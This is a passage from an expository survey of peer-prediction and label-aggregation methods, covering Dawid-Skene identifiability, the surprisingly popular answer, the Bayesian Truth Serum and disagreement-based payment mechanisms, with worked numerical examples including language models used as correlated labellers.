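Restoring the names of one reporter's labels also depends on the other reporters being honest. If everyone swaps labels, the payer names the reporter's labels by comparing them with the others' swapped labels and finds no inconsistency. The theorem that honesty can't pay more than relabelling in every world therefore still applies to a payer who meets the condition of Zheng and colleagues.

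### Asking for beliefs about the truth

A payer might prefer to ask each reporter how likely the item is to be good, or how good she expects it to be. Zheng and colleagues study this when the payer is unsure how accurate each reporter is and the reporters' errors are independent given the item's true quality.

Scoring an expert against other people's reports can fail to distinguish beliefs that scoring against the truth would distinguish. Suppose items are excellent, good or bad, and a layman calls them "good" with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. An expert who is certain that an item is good expects the layman to say "good" with probability 0.6, and so does an expert who thinks it is equally likely to be excellent or bad. Zheng and colleagues prove that a payer who pays separately for each item can elicit the expert's full belief only if different beliefs about the quality always lead to different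 predictions about everyone else's signals. More items don't help here, because they don't change what the layman's report reveals about each one.

A second layman does help. If the item is certainly good, both laymen say "good" with probability 0.36. If it is equally likely to be excellent or bad, that probability is 0.45. In the drug trial, a second patient made it possible to elicit the company's uncertainty in the same way.

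The payer can't always avoid the problem by asking for less information. If she could observe the true quality, she could elicit the expected number of stars on a three-star scale without learning anything else about the reporter's belief. But Zheng and colleagues show that with two reporters and separate payments for each item, she can elicit an average under the reporter's belief only if it reveals the whole belief.

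If the payer knows how common each level of quality is, their condition is also sufficient. They point to an earlier payment by Kong and Schoenebeck. For each possible quality, the payer multiplies the two reporters' probabilities and divides by how common that quality is, then adds up the results and pays the logarithm of the sum. If half of all items are good and both reporters put the chance of good at 0.8, the sum is 1.36. If one reports 0.8 and the other 0.2, it is 0.64. But if both reverse their beliefs and report 0.2, the sum is again 1.36, so they are paid the same as when both report 0.8.

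### When one answer depends on another item

Many of these guarantees assume that a reporter treats every item the same way. *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) drops this assumption, which does not always hold. People taking multiple-choice tests, for example, tend to avoid giving the same letter five times in a row, and graders compare each essay with the others in the pile.

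The simplest trick uses the order of the items. If two reporters say "good" about every odd-numbered item and "bad" about every even-numbered one, they always agree on the same item and agree about half the time on different items. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment would give them about 50 cents for this and 15.5 cents for honesty. The payer can stop it by shuffling the items separately for each reporter.

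Shuffling doesn't stop a reporter from using what she has seen on other items. Suppose 80 percent of photographs show dogs, 10 percent wolves and 10 percent cats, and her peer is honest:

| | Peer says "wolf" | Peer says "dog" | Peer says "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporter sees wolf** | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| **Reporter sees cat** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Suppose a labeler gains $1 if her label matches a second labeler's on the same photograph and loses $1 if it matches his label on another one. If she sees a wolf and knows nothing about the other photograph, "wolf" earns her 15 cents on average (a 25% chance of gaining $1 minus a 10% chance of losing $1), and "dog" loses her 10 cents. But if she has seen that the other photograph shows a cat, she knows he probably won't call it a dog. "Wolf" then earns her 20 cents and "dog" earns her 60, so she does better by calling the wolf a dog.

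Zhang and Schoenebeck found such failures of Correlated Agreement by a computer search over problems with three labels. They fix the problem by choosing the comparison item from those only the peer has labelled, so nothing the reporter has seen helps her predict his answer to it. Honesty is then an equilibrium even if she can use any strategy across items. Their *matching agreement* mechanism also ensures that no combination of such strategies pays either reporter more than honesty. The payer asks whether the reporter's label is more likely to belong with the peer's label on the same item or with his label on the comparison item, and rewards or fines her accordingly. With two labels and signals that tend to agree, this gives the same payments as the amended version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, so the joint swap still earns as much as honesty.

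Kong's payment does not fit their method, and it also has a weakness if reporters know how the payer will pair the items. In the running example, a reporter could look at one item in each pair, label it honestly, and give the other item the opposite label. Against an honest peer, each pair would still score 0.155 on average, so she would earn the full payment for half the work. If the payer draws the pairs at random after collecting the reports, a reporter who looks at only two of the four items can earn no more than half the full payment.

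All these repairs assume that the signal is the only thing a reporter learns from an item. Zhang and Schoenebeck state this assumption explicitly, because shuffling can hide an item's position in the list but not the item's length or colour.

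## If everyone reports honestly, can the true labels be worked out?

Suppose everyone reports honestly. The payer has the reporters' signals for as many items as she likes, but still doesn't know which items are good. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. If two different values would produce the same distribution, the payer can't tell which is right by collecting more data.

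The standard model for this problem comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to know how often each observer makes mistakes when nobody knows the patients' true condition. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery, as Walter and Irwig (1988) describe in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*.

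In the model, each item has a hidden true label, and each reporter has her own error rates, which may differ between good and bad items. Errors are independent given the true label, so if we know that an item is good, learning that one reporter called it bad doesn't help us predict what another reporter said. The reports are related only because they all depend on the same true label.

### One reporter

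A reporter who says "good" about 62 percent of items could be perfect, fairly accurate or rather poor:

| Share of items that are good | How often she is right | Good items called "good" | Bad items called "good" | All items called "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.62** | 1.00 | 0.620 | 0 | 0.62 |
| **0.70** | 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.060 | 0.62 |
| **0.90** | 0.65 | 0.585 | 0.035 | 0.62 |

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives a general proof. Let a be the probability that the reporter says "good" about a bad item, and b the probability that she says it about a good one. For any a below 0.62 and any b above 0.62, she says "good" about exactly 62 percent of all items if the share of good items is (0.62 − a)/(b − a).

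Hanada and Futami show that a classifier's scores and unreliable labels aren't enough to check whether the classifier's probabilities are right. In their example, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a reporter calls 35 percent of the lowest-scoring items "good", rising steadily to 65 percent of the highest-scoring ones. If she is right 80 percent of the time, 75 percent of the highest-scoring items are good. If she is right 90 percent of the time, only about 69 percent are. The data are identical in both cases, but the classifier's probabilities are off by an average of 12.5 percentage points in the first and 15.6 in the second.

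### Two reporters

Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies that the payer can observe. With n reporters, the unknowns are two error rates for each reporter and the share of good items, or 2n + 1 in total. The reports can combine in 2ⁿ ways, but the frequencies of these combinations must add up to 1, so only 2ⁿ − 1 of them are independent.

| Reporters | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
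|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 1 |
| **2** | 5 | 3 |
| **3** | 7 | 7 |

The two reporters in the running example agree on "good" for 50 percent of items and on "bad" for 20 percent. It may be that 84.5 percent of items are good, and each reporter recognises 76.9 percent of them and never calls a bad item good. It may also be that only 38.75 percent are good, and each reporter recognises all of them but also calls about 42.9 percent of the bad items good. Every share of good items between these two fits the data equally well.

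Knowing the share of good items isn't enough either. In an example from Hanada and Futami, half of all items are good, and two reporters both say "good" about 31 percent of items and "bad" about another 31 percent. The first reporter could be right 90 percent of the time and the second 65 percent, or the other way round, so the payer can't tell which of them to trust more.

Yes, if the items can be sorted into two groups with different shares of good items, and the reporters' error rates are the same in both. Each group provides three frequencies, so together they provide six, which matches the number of unknowns. Hanada and Futami split the items into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, then apply a method that Hui and Walter developed for medical tests in 1980.

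The method is easiest to follow when both reporters have the same error rates. In any group of items,

P(both say "good") = (a + b) × P(one reporter says "good") − ab.

Suppose each of two reporters calls 62 percent of the items in the first group "good" and 44 percent in the second, and both call the same item "good" 46 percent of the time in the first group and 28 percent in the second. Let a and b be the rates at which each reporter says "good" about bad items and good items. Then 0.46 = 0.62(a + b) − ab and 0.28 = 0.44(a + b) − ab. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a + b = 1, so ab = 0.16, and the two rates are 0.2 and 0.8. If the reporters say "good" more often about good items, b is 0.8, and 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second are good.

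Such estimates can be very imprecise, especially when the groups have similar shares of good items. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an analysis of 411 American trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. The two groups were burglaries and car thefts. The analysis estimated that judges would convict 0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

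### Three reporters

With three reporters, the payer no longer needs separate groups. Let μ be the share of good items, and call b − a a reporter's *gap*. The gap is 0.6 for someone who is right about 80 percent of both good and bad items, and zero for someone who ignores the items. Two reporters both say "good" more often than they would by chance, and under the model the difference is

C = μ(1 − μ) × first gap × second gap.

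Three reporters form three pairs, which give three such equations. The payer can also count "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0, subtract each reporter's average from her report, multiply the three results for each item, and average the products over all items. Under the model, this average is

T = μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2μ) × the product of all three gaps.

If she divides T² by the product of the three values of C, the gaps cancel, which leaves

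(1 − 2μ)² / μ(1 − μ).

Suppose 70 percent of items are good and each reporter is right 80 percent of the time. Each C is then 0.0756 and T is −0.0181, so the ratio is 0.762. This means μ(1 − μ) is 0.21, so the share of good items must be either 0.7 or 0.3. Once the payer chooses between the two, she can calculate everyone's error rates.

Hanada and Futami use this argument to prove that three reporters are enough if both kinds of item occur, the reporters' errors are independent given the truth, all three gaps differ from zero, and the payer knows whether one of the gaps is positive or negative. If one reporter chooses her labels by tossing a coin, her gap is zero and the payer effectively has only two reporters.

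*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to cover any number of labels. Each reporter has a table with one row of report probabilities for each true label. Her *Kruskal rank* is the largest number k such that any k rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With r true labels, three reporters determine everything except the names of the labels if their Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2r + 2. With two true labels, the ranks must add up to six and none can be more than two, so each reporter must treat good and bad items differently.

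Counting unknowns is only a rough guide to whether they can be worked out. Suppose items are excellent, good or bad, and four laymen call each one "good" or "bad". There are 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, but Allman and colleagues cite a proof that infinitely many combinations of the unknowns fit the same data. They show that five laymen are enough, except for combinations of error rates that would have zero probability if the rates were drawn at random from a continuous range.

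### From error rates to labels

A payer who knows all the error rates still has to guess the individual labels. With 70 percent good items and three reporters who are each right 80 percent of the time, the reports have these probabilities:

| Reports | Item is good | Item is bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three say "good"** | 0.3584 | 0.0024 | 0.3608 |
| **Two say "good"** | 0.2688 | 0.0288 | 0.2976 |
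| **One says "good"** | 0.0672 | 0.1152 | 0.1824 |
| **None says "good"** | 0.0056 | 0.1536 | 0.1592 |

If two of the three reporters say "good", the item is good with probability 0.2688/0.2976, or 0.903. The payer's best guess is always the majority's answer, which is wrong for 10.4 percent of items. More items would improve her estimates of the error rates, but only more or better reporters would make her wrong less often.

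Dawid and Skene estimate the error rates and the labels together. Their algorithm starts with a guess about each item, such as the majority's answer, and calculates the error rates those guesses imply. It then uses those rates to revise the probability that each item is good, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. They call it "slow but sure", although it may settle on estimates that aren't the best fit.

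Walter and Irwig fitted the model to the reports of three radiologists who checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung lining. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. In the best fit, 5.4 percent of the men had the condition, and the radiologists missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of the cases and wrongly reported the condition in 1.1, 3.5 and 1.0 percent of the healthy men.

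### Which group is the good one?

The calculation for three reporters left two possible shares of good items, 0.7 and 0.3. If the share is 0.3 and each reporter is right only 20 percent of the time, the two middle columns of the table swap and the totals stay the same. Three "good" reports then mean the item is almost certainly bad.

Statisticians call this *label swapping*. It leaves the same tie as the relabelling strategy, although here nobody misreports. Adding reporters or items doesn't break the tie, because exchanging the two true labels never changes the probability of any combination of reports.

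The radiologists' data also have a mirror-image solution, in which 94.6 percent of the men have thickened linings and the first radiologist reports the condition in 1.1 percent of the men who have it and 76.5 percent of those who don't. Walter and Irwig didn't have to consider this solution because they started their calculation from the majority's opinion.

The usual solution is to assume that reporters do better than chance. Assuming this about one person is enough, because her agreement with the others shows whether they also do better than chance. In *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, Chen and Golab (2026) assume that everyone who reports her signal honestly is wrong less than half the time.

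The reports alone can never disprove the assumption that one particular reporter beats chance. If she does worse than chance in one explanation of the data, she does better than chance in the mirror-image explanation, which flips every true label and fits the data equally well. The payer therefore needs some other reason to believe the assumption. For radiologists, their training is a good reason. But when people are asked whether popular misconceptions are true, most may honestly give the wrong answer.

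### When reporters make the same mistakes

Assuming that reporters' errors are independent is a stronger assumption than assuming that reporters beat chance. Suppose 70 percent of items look good, but an item's appearance matches its true quality only 75 percent of the time. Each reporter judges the appearance correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The reports have exactly the totals in the table above, so a payer who uses the model concludes that the reporters are right about quality 80 percent of the time. They are right only 65 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). The payer has estimated how well they judge appearance, because appearance is what makes their reports agree.

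Walter and Irwig warn that reporters who tend to make the same mistakes agree more often than the model allows for, so the payer will underestimate their error rates. Spencer gives an example from Pepe and Janes (2007), *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, in which the results of three tests for hearing loss could be compared with a much more reliable diagnosis of the same people, which served as the truth.

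| | False alarms, model | False alarms, actual | Missed cases, model | Missed cases, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test 1** | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| **Test 2** | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| **Test 3** | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model also estimated that 54 percent of people had hearing loss, when 42 percent did. Pepe and Janes conclude that the model's estimates "clearly have no basis" when errors aren't independent.

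With three reporters, the payer can't check for this, because the model has seven unknowns and there are only seven frequencies. Four reporters provide 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so the payer can test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig caution that the test may miss real dependence, and that a poor fit can have other causes. In the example above, the reports will fit the model perfectly however many reporters judge appearance, so a good fit doesn't prove that the errors are independent.

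If the payer drops the assumption of independence without replacing it, she learns nothing about the share of good items. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026). Let p be the observed probability of some combination of reports, and suppose good and bad items both produce it with probability p. If the share of good items is μ, the combination's overall probability is μp + (1 − μ)p, which equals p for every μ. Assuming that good items get at least as many "good" reports as bad ones doesn't help, because the two could still be equal. A statistician whose intervals contain the true share 95 percent of the time in all such cases must answer "between 0 and 100 percent" at least 90 percent of the time, however many items she has.

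Researchers use several language models as labellers, and such models share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models' judgements with trusted labels. The errors of ten models had an average correlation of 0.21, so averaging their votes was only about as precise as averaging the votes of 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

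Researchers still use Dawid and Skene's model with such labellers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two language models, too few to determine the error rates from the reports alone. The study sets the starting values from 400 human labels and builds in the expectation that both models are usually right. It also assumes that the models' errors are independent.

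## Can asking reporters to predict each other reveal the truth?

The payer can also ask each reporter how she expects the others to answer. These predictions can help with a single question, whereas Dawid and Skene's method needs many items. The payer can use the predictions to tell apart two situations in which people give the same answers with the same confidence.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, illustrate this by asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most respondents said yes to both, but Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg. Many probably knew only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city, while the minority who said no to Philadelphia probably knew about Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people didn't correct the majority, because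 both sides were about equally confident.

### Same votes, same confidence, opposite answers

Better reasoning wouldn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues show this with a model in which a very large number of people vote honestly for the answer they think more likely. Nobody is certain of the answer, but everyone agrees on how likely "yes" was beforehand and on how people would vote in either case:

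| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance beforehand that "yes" is right** | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| **Share voting yes if "yes" is right** | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| **Share voting yes if "no" is right** | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Right answer** | No | Yes |
| **Actual share voting yes** | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each person treats her own vote as evidence and applies Bayes' rule. Someone who votes yes on Philadelphia believes that she is right with probability

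(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

For a yes voter on Columbia, the probability is

(1/3 × 2/3) / (1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/6) = 2/3.

The same calculation for no voters gives

(5/12 × 1/3) / (5/12 × 1/3 + 7/12 × 1/21) = 5/6

on Philadelphia and

(2/3 × 5/6) / (2/3 × 5/6 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 5/6

on Columbia. On both questions, two thirds of people vote yes with confidence 2/3, and one third vote no with confidence 5/6. A majority vote gives "yes" both times, and so does a vote weighted by confidence. Choosing the side with the higher average confidence gives "no" both times. Any other rule based on votes and confidences must also treat the two questions alike, so it can't be right about both.

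Prelec and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of answers and signals. Even if the payer knows exactly how common each signal is and what probability people with each signal give to each answer, she can pick any answer and build a model that fits these data and makes that answer right. She divides each signal's observed share by the probability that people with that signal give to the chosen answer. She then scales the results to sum to one, which gives the probability the model must assign to each signal beforehand.

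In the example, assuming that "yes" is right gives (2/3)/(2/3) = 1 for yes votes and (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 for no votes. People must then have expected a third of votes to be yes, as in the Columbia model. Assuming that "no" is right gives 2 for yes votes and 0.4 for no votes, so people must have expected five sixths of votes to be yes, as in the Philadelphia model.

### What the predictions add

The payer therefore needs to know how common people expected each vote to be, and their predictions tell her. A yes voter on Philadelphia thinks there is a 2/3 chance that 20/21 of people vote yes, and a 1/3 chance that only 2/3 do. Her prediction is the average, 6/7. The other predictions follow in the same way:

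| Share of yes votes | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted by yes voters** | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| **Predicted by no voters** | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| **Average prediction** | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| **Actual** | 0.67 | 0.67 |

"No" gets more votes than predicted on the Philadelphia question, and "yes" does on the Columbia question. Prelec and colleagues call such an answer *surprisingly popular* and propose choosing it instead of the most popular one, since it is the right answer in both models.

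Choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted is provably correct for two answers under the model's assumptions. People vote for an answer only if their evidence makes it likely enough, so an answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong. Each person's prediction for an answer is an average of its vote shares in those two cases. For the right answer, that prediction equals the actual share if the person is certain the answer is right, and is lower otherwise. The average prediction for the right answer is therefore too low unless everyone votes for it.

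With three or more answers, several may get more votes than predicted. The payer can then divide each answer's share of the votes by the share people expected beforehand, which she works out from the predictions. For Philadelphia, this gives 0.8 for "yes" and 2 for "no". The right answer has the highest ratio if there is one signal for each answer and those who vote for an answer always give it a higher probability than others do. The second condition can fail. Suppose some people give answers a and b probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and nobody else gives a more than 0.40. If a is right, these people are the best informed about it, but they vote for b, so the method picks b.

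The proof for two answers also assumes infinitely many voters who know how people would vote if either answer were correct. Small departures from these assumptions needn't matter. If each voter assumes that the answer she thinks more likely is correct and predicts the vote share accordingly, the average predicted "yes" share for the Philadelphia question is 0.86, and "no" is still surprisingly popular. But people who find the prediction too hard may say 50 percent. If just under half of both "yes" and "no" voters do this, the average prediction falls below the actual "yes" share of 0.67, and the rule wrongly returns "yes".

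The assumption that people's signals are independent given the right answer is more important. In the earlier example, reporters judged an item's appearance, which matched its quality only 75 percent of the time. If a bad item looks good, 80 percent of them will say "good", but on average they will predict that about 68 percent will, so "good" will be surprisingly popular even though it is wrong. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the best answer given people's evidence may be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

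### Tests with real people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. They asked students and other volunteers about state capitals, online workers about general knowledge, dermatologists about skin lesions, and art professionals and students about the prices of paintings. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. On items where people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8 percent fewer errors than the majority, 24.2 percent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote, and 22.2 percent fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. The last difference wasn't statistically significant.

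With the paintings, the rule corrected for voters' shared caution. People know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitate to call any painting expensive. An average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10 percent of the time because everyone's vote reflected this caution. The rule needed only about a quarter of votes, instead of half, to call a work expensive.

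The size of the gain depended on the questions. Errors fell by 48 percent on state capitals, where every question named the state's largest city, making the kind of mistake the rule corrects more likely. They fell by only 14 percent on general knowledge, where the average prediction was between 40 and 60 percent for 81 percent of the items, compared with 22 percent in the other studies. The rule has few chances to overturn a majority when predictions are in that range.

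Later tests on future events found smaller gains or none. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked students about American football, online workers about the 2018 US elections, and a group made up mostly of basketball fans about basketball. They also compared everyone's predictions with those of people who did well on a quiz about the subject.

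| Correct predictions | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Football, everyone** | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| **Football, high quiz scores** | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| **Elections, everyone** | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| **Elections, high quiz scores** | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| **Elections, self-described experts** | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| **Basketball, everyone** | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

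The rule did best among people who knew the subject well, but its lead over the majority was only two and a half football games out of 216 and three and a half elections out of 110. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight were more accurate in all three studies. Rutchick and colleagues also describe an earlier football test by Lee and others in which the majority beat the rule. Perhaps the rule helps less with games because nobody knows the result beforehand, whereas some people do know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital.

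There are theoretical limits too. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) measures how much worse a decision-maker does than one who knows the information structure. It shows that this loss can be unavoidable even with predictions about others, and that in some cases the predictions don't reduce it at all. It also finds limits on what small groups of dissimilar people can provide. Research on the rule has continued, including on questions that ask people to rank several options, for which *SP-Rank* (2026) offers a data set.

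### The Bayesian Truth Serum

So far, we have assumed that people answer honestly. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that methods for finding the correct answer usually assume that nobody cares which answer wins. Someone who wants "no" to win could predict very few "no" votes, to make the actual number look surprisingly high. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people with the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004 for questions whose true answers nobody can check.

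Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. She then receives two scores:

- The *prediction score* is higher the better she predicted the others' answers. It uses the logarithmic scoring rule, so she does best to state what she really expects.
- The *information score* is the logarithm of the actual share of people who gave her answer, divided by the share that others predicted. It is positive if her answer is surprisingly popular.

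The payer doesn't need to know the information structure, because people's predictions take its place. In the Philadelphia model, if everyone else is honest, people expect these information scores:

| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks "yes" is more likely** | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| **Thinks "no" is more likely** | −0.14 | 0.32 |

Someone who thinks Philadelphia isn't the capital expects to be in the minority, since she predicts only two "no" votes in seven. But "yes" voters predict only one in seven, so she expects "no" to get more votes than most people predict. Once the votes are counted, "no" voters score 0.62 on average and "yes" voters score −0.19.

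Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, explain why the information score rewards honesty. Let b be a reporter's answer, a the signal of a peer who predicts it, and c everyone else's answers. By Bayes' rule,

log [P(b | a, c) / P(b | a)] = log [P(c | a, b) / P(c | a)].

The left side is how much more likely her answer looks, given the others' answers, than the peer predicted. In a very large group, this is the information score, because the share of people who gave her answer equals P(b | a, c). The right side is how much her answer improves a forecast of the others' answers. A false answer makes that forecast worse on average, so honesty earns the most. The equation depends on the logarithm. In an example with three labels, Schoenebeck and Yu use the squared-error score instead, and a reporter earns 0.088 on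 average if she is honest but 0.099 if she always reports the first label as the second.

The method needs a large group, and how large depends on the information structure, which the payer doesn't know. It also assumes that everyone's signals are independent given the true state and equally informative about it.

### Prediction after seeing a report

Zhang and Chen designed a mechanism that needs only three reporters and works without these assumptions. Everyone first reports a label. Each reporter then sees one other person's label and predicts the labels of everyone else. The payer scores these predictions with a strictly proper scoring rule. She pays each reporter based on their own score and the score of the person who saw their label, so a reporter earns more if their label helps that person predict well.

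Suppose half of all items are good and each of three reporters is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The second reporter sees the first one's label and gives these probabilities that the third will say "good":

| | Second reporter saw good | Second reporter saw bad |
|---|---|---|
| **First says "good"** | 0.765 | 0.500 |
| **First says "bad"** | 0.500 | 0.235 |

If the first reporter saw good and the others are honest, then under the squared-error score she expects 0.798 for saying "good" and 0.728 for saying "bad". The payer doesn't have to work out the probabilities in the table, because the second reporter does.

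Zhang and Chen prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium under a condition they call *second-order stochastic relevance*. It requires that, for any two signals a reporter might have, someone else's prediction would be worse if the reporter gave the wrong one. The condition fails if three reporters always see the same thing. The second reporter then already knows what the third saw, so the first reporter's label doesn't change his prediction, whether it is honest or false.

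Zhang and Chen consider their condition only slightly stricter than stochastic relevance. They leave open whether stochastic relevance alone would be enough when the payer doesn't know the information structure. Reporters could again write down their plans in advance instead of answering in two rounds, but that would make the form much longer, and they already have to predict combinations of labels.

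### Telling the two worlds apart

The simplest way to use predictions is to check whether reporters who give the same label also make the same prediction. Kong and Schoenebeck do this in their *Truthful Mechanism*, which is essentially the same as an earlier mechanism by Radanovic and Faltings. Each reporter gives a label and predicts a peer's label. The payer scores the prediction and fines the reporter if she and her peer give the same label but different predictions. With the squared-error score, the fine is proportional to the squared difference between the predictions.

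One payment rule can now make honesty strictly best in both of the earlier worlds, which payments for labels on a single item couldn't do. In the running example, honest people who predict that a peer will say "good" with probability 0.429 say "bad" themselves, so a reporter who makes that prediction risks a fine if she says "good". In the other world, honest people who make the same prediction say "good", so she risks a fine if she says "bad". She could avoid the fine by changing both her label and her prediction, but the false prediction would lower her prediction score.

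Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium for any symmetric prior in which different signals lead to different predictions. The result requires a common prior, because reporters who start from different beliefs may honestly give the same label but different predictions.

### Swapping the predictions too

Asking for predictions doesn't let the payer tell honest reports from relabelled ones, because reporters can relabel their predictions too. Suppose everyone in the Columbia model swaps "yes" and "no" in both answers. One third now say "yes", and the average prediction for "yes" is 0.58. "No" is surprisingly popular, so the payer concludes that Columbia isn't the capital. Honest people would give the same answers about a city for which the chances of "yes" and "no" were reversed. Each person's Bayesian Truth Serum scores also stay the same, because the swap changes the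 labels on the actual and predicted shares but not their values.

The Truthful Mechanism can't detect the swap either. People with the same label would still make the same prediction, so nobody would pay a fine.

A similar tie arises when researchers combine the answers of language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the probability of one model's answer given another's. Under its formula, two models that are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of two-option questions, and so do two models that are each right 20 percent of the time. With four options, the figures are 65 and 25 percent. The tie disappears because the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely and that models err independently, but we have seen that language models often make the same mistakes.

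### Rewarding disagreement

Honesty can't always pay more than relabelling, so the payer can only try to make it pay more than every other strategy. The Truthful Mechanism doesn't achieve this, because if everyone always says "good" and predicts that everyone else will too, their predictions are perfect and nobody pays a fine.

Kong and Schoenebeck's *Disagreement Mechanism* fixes this in two steps. First, the payer splits the reporters into two groups, runs the Truthful Mechanism within each, and subtracts each group's earnings from the other's pay. The two groups' payments then add up to zero, and reporters' incentives stay the same because they can't affect what the other group earns.

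Then she gives each reporter a reward that depends on two other reporters. If those two gave different labels, the reward is larger the further apart their predictions are, but if they gave the same label, any difference between their predictions lowers it. The amounts from the first step cancel out across the group, so the average payment equals the average of this reward.

Kong and Schoenebeck measure the distance between two predictions by adding up the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. In the running example, honest reporters predict 0.769 or 0.429, which are 0.125 apart by this measure. Two honest reporters give different labels 30 percent of the time, so the average reward is 0.038. The average is also 0.038 if everyone swaps the labels, and zero if everyone always says "good".

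Other strategies bring the predictions closer together. Suppose everyone who sees bad picks her label by tossing a coin. The predictions become 0.885 and 0.714, and the divergence between them is only 0.047. Some people who say "good" will also have seen bad, and their predictions will differ from those of people who saw good, which lowers the reward further. The proof uses the fact that applying the same random rule to two distributions can't move them further apart.

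The theorem requires that reporters share a symmetric prior and that each signal leave every other signal possible. Different signals must lead to different predictions, and no two labels may always occur in a fixed ratio to each other, since merging such labels would lose no information. With m labels, the weight on the prediction score must be less than 1/(4m) of the weight on the fine for inconsistency, or one eighth with two labels. The theorem also requires at least three reporters, though Schoenebeck and Yu later described the mechanism as working for six.

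Under these conditions, honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except those that merely relabel the honest answers. Reporters who use different strategies can sometimes earn more than honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck give an example with as many reporters as labels, in which each reporter always gives a different label and correctly predicts that nobody else will give it. Their predictions are further apart than honest ones, although nobody has looked at the item. The most that such coordination can add to reporters' pay shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so it gains them little in large groups.

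Schoenebeck and Yu remove the restriction to identical strategies. They need only three reporters, who needn't be interchangeable. One of them, the *expert*, predicts a second person's label before and after seeing a third person's. In one version, the payments add up to twice the improvement in the expert's logarithmic score. With the three reporters who are each right 80 percent of the time, the total averages 0.068 if everyone is honest and is zero if the other two always say "good". If second-order stochastic relevance holds for every ordering of the three people and every combination of signals is possible, honesty is a strict equilibrium and pays the group more than any other equilibrium except relabelling.

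Without a symmetric prior, this exception includes equilibria in which each person relabels differently. For example, one person might swap her labels while the expert knows about the swap and interprets them correctly. Her reports would then improve the expert's predictions as much as honest reports would.

Asking for predictions can have a further advantage over comparing labels across many items. Schoenebeck and Yu describe a referee who likes a paper but thinks its topic is unpopular. A payer who has learned from all papers how referees' opinions are related may predict other referees' opinions of this paper badly, but an expert who has read it can take its topic into account. But the payer needs people who are able and willing to make such predictions. Lehmann suggests that simple and intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and use.

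## Could reporters agree on an easier cue instead, and do they?

The referee who liked a paper on an unpopular topic had read it, but she could instead have judged it on its length and expected the other referees to do the same. Most of the guarantees so far assume that a reporter learns only one thing about each item, her signal. But anyone who glances at an essay also notices its length, its neatness and the number of spelling mistakes. Any such feature can serve as a *shared cue*, which all the reporters report in place of the quality they were asked about.

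### Reporting length instead of quality
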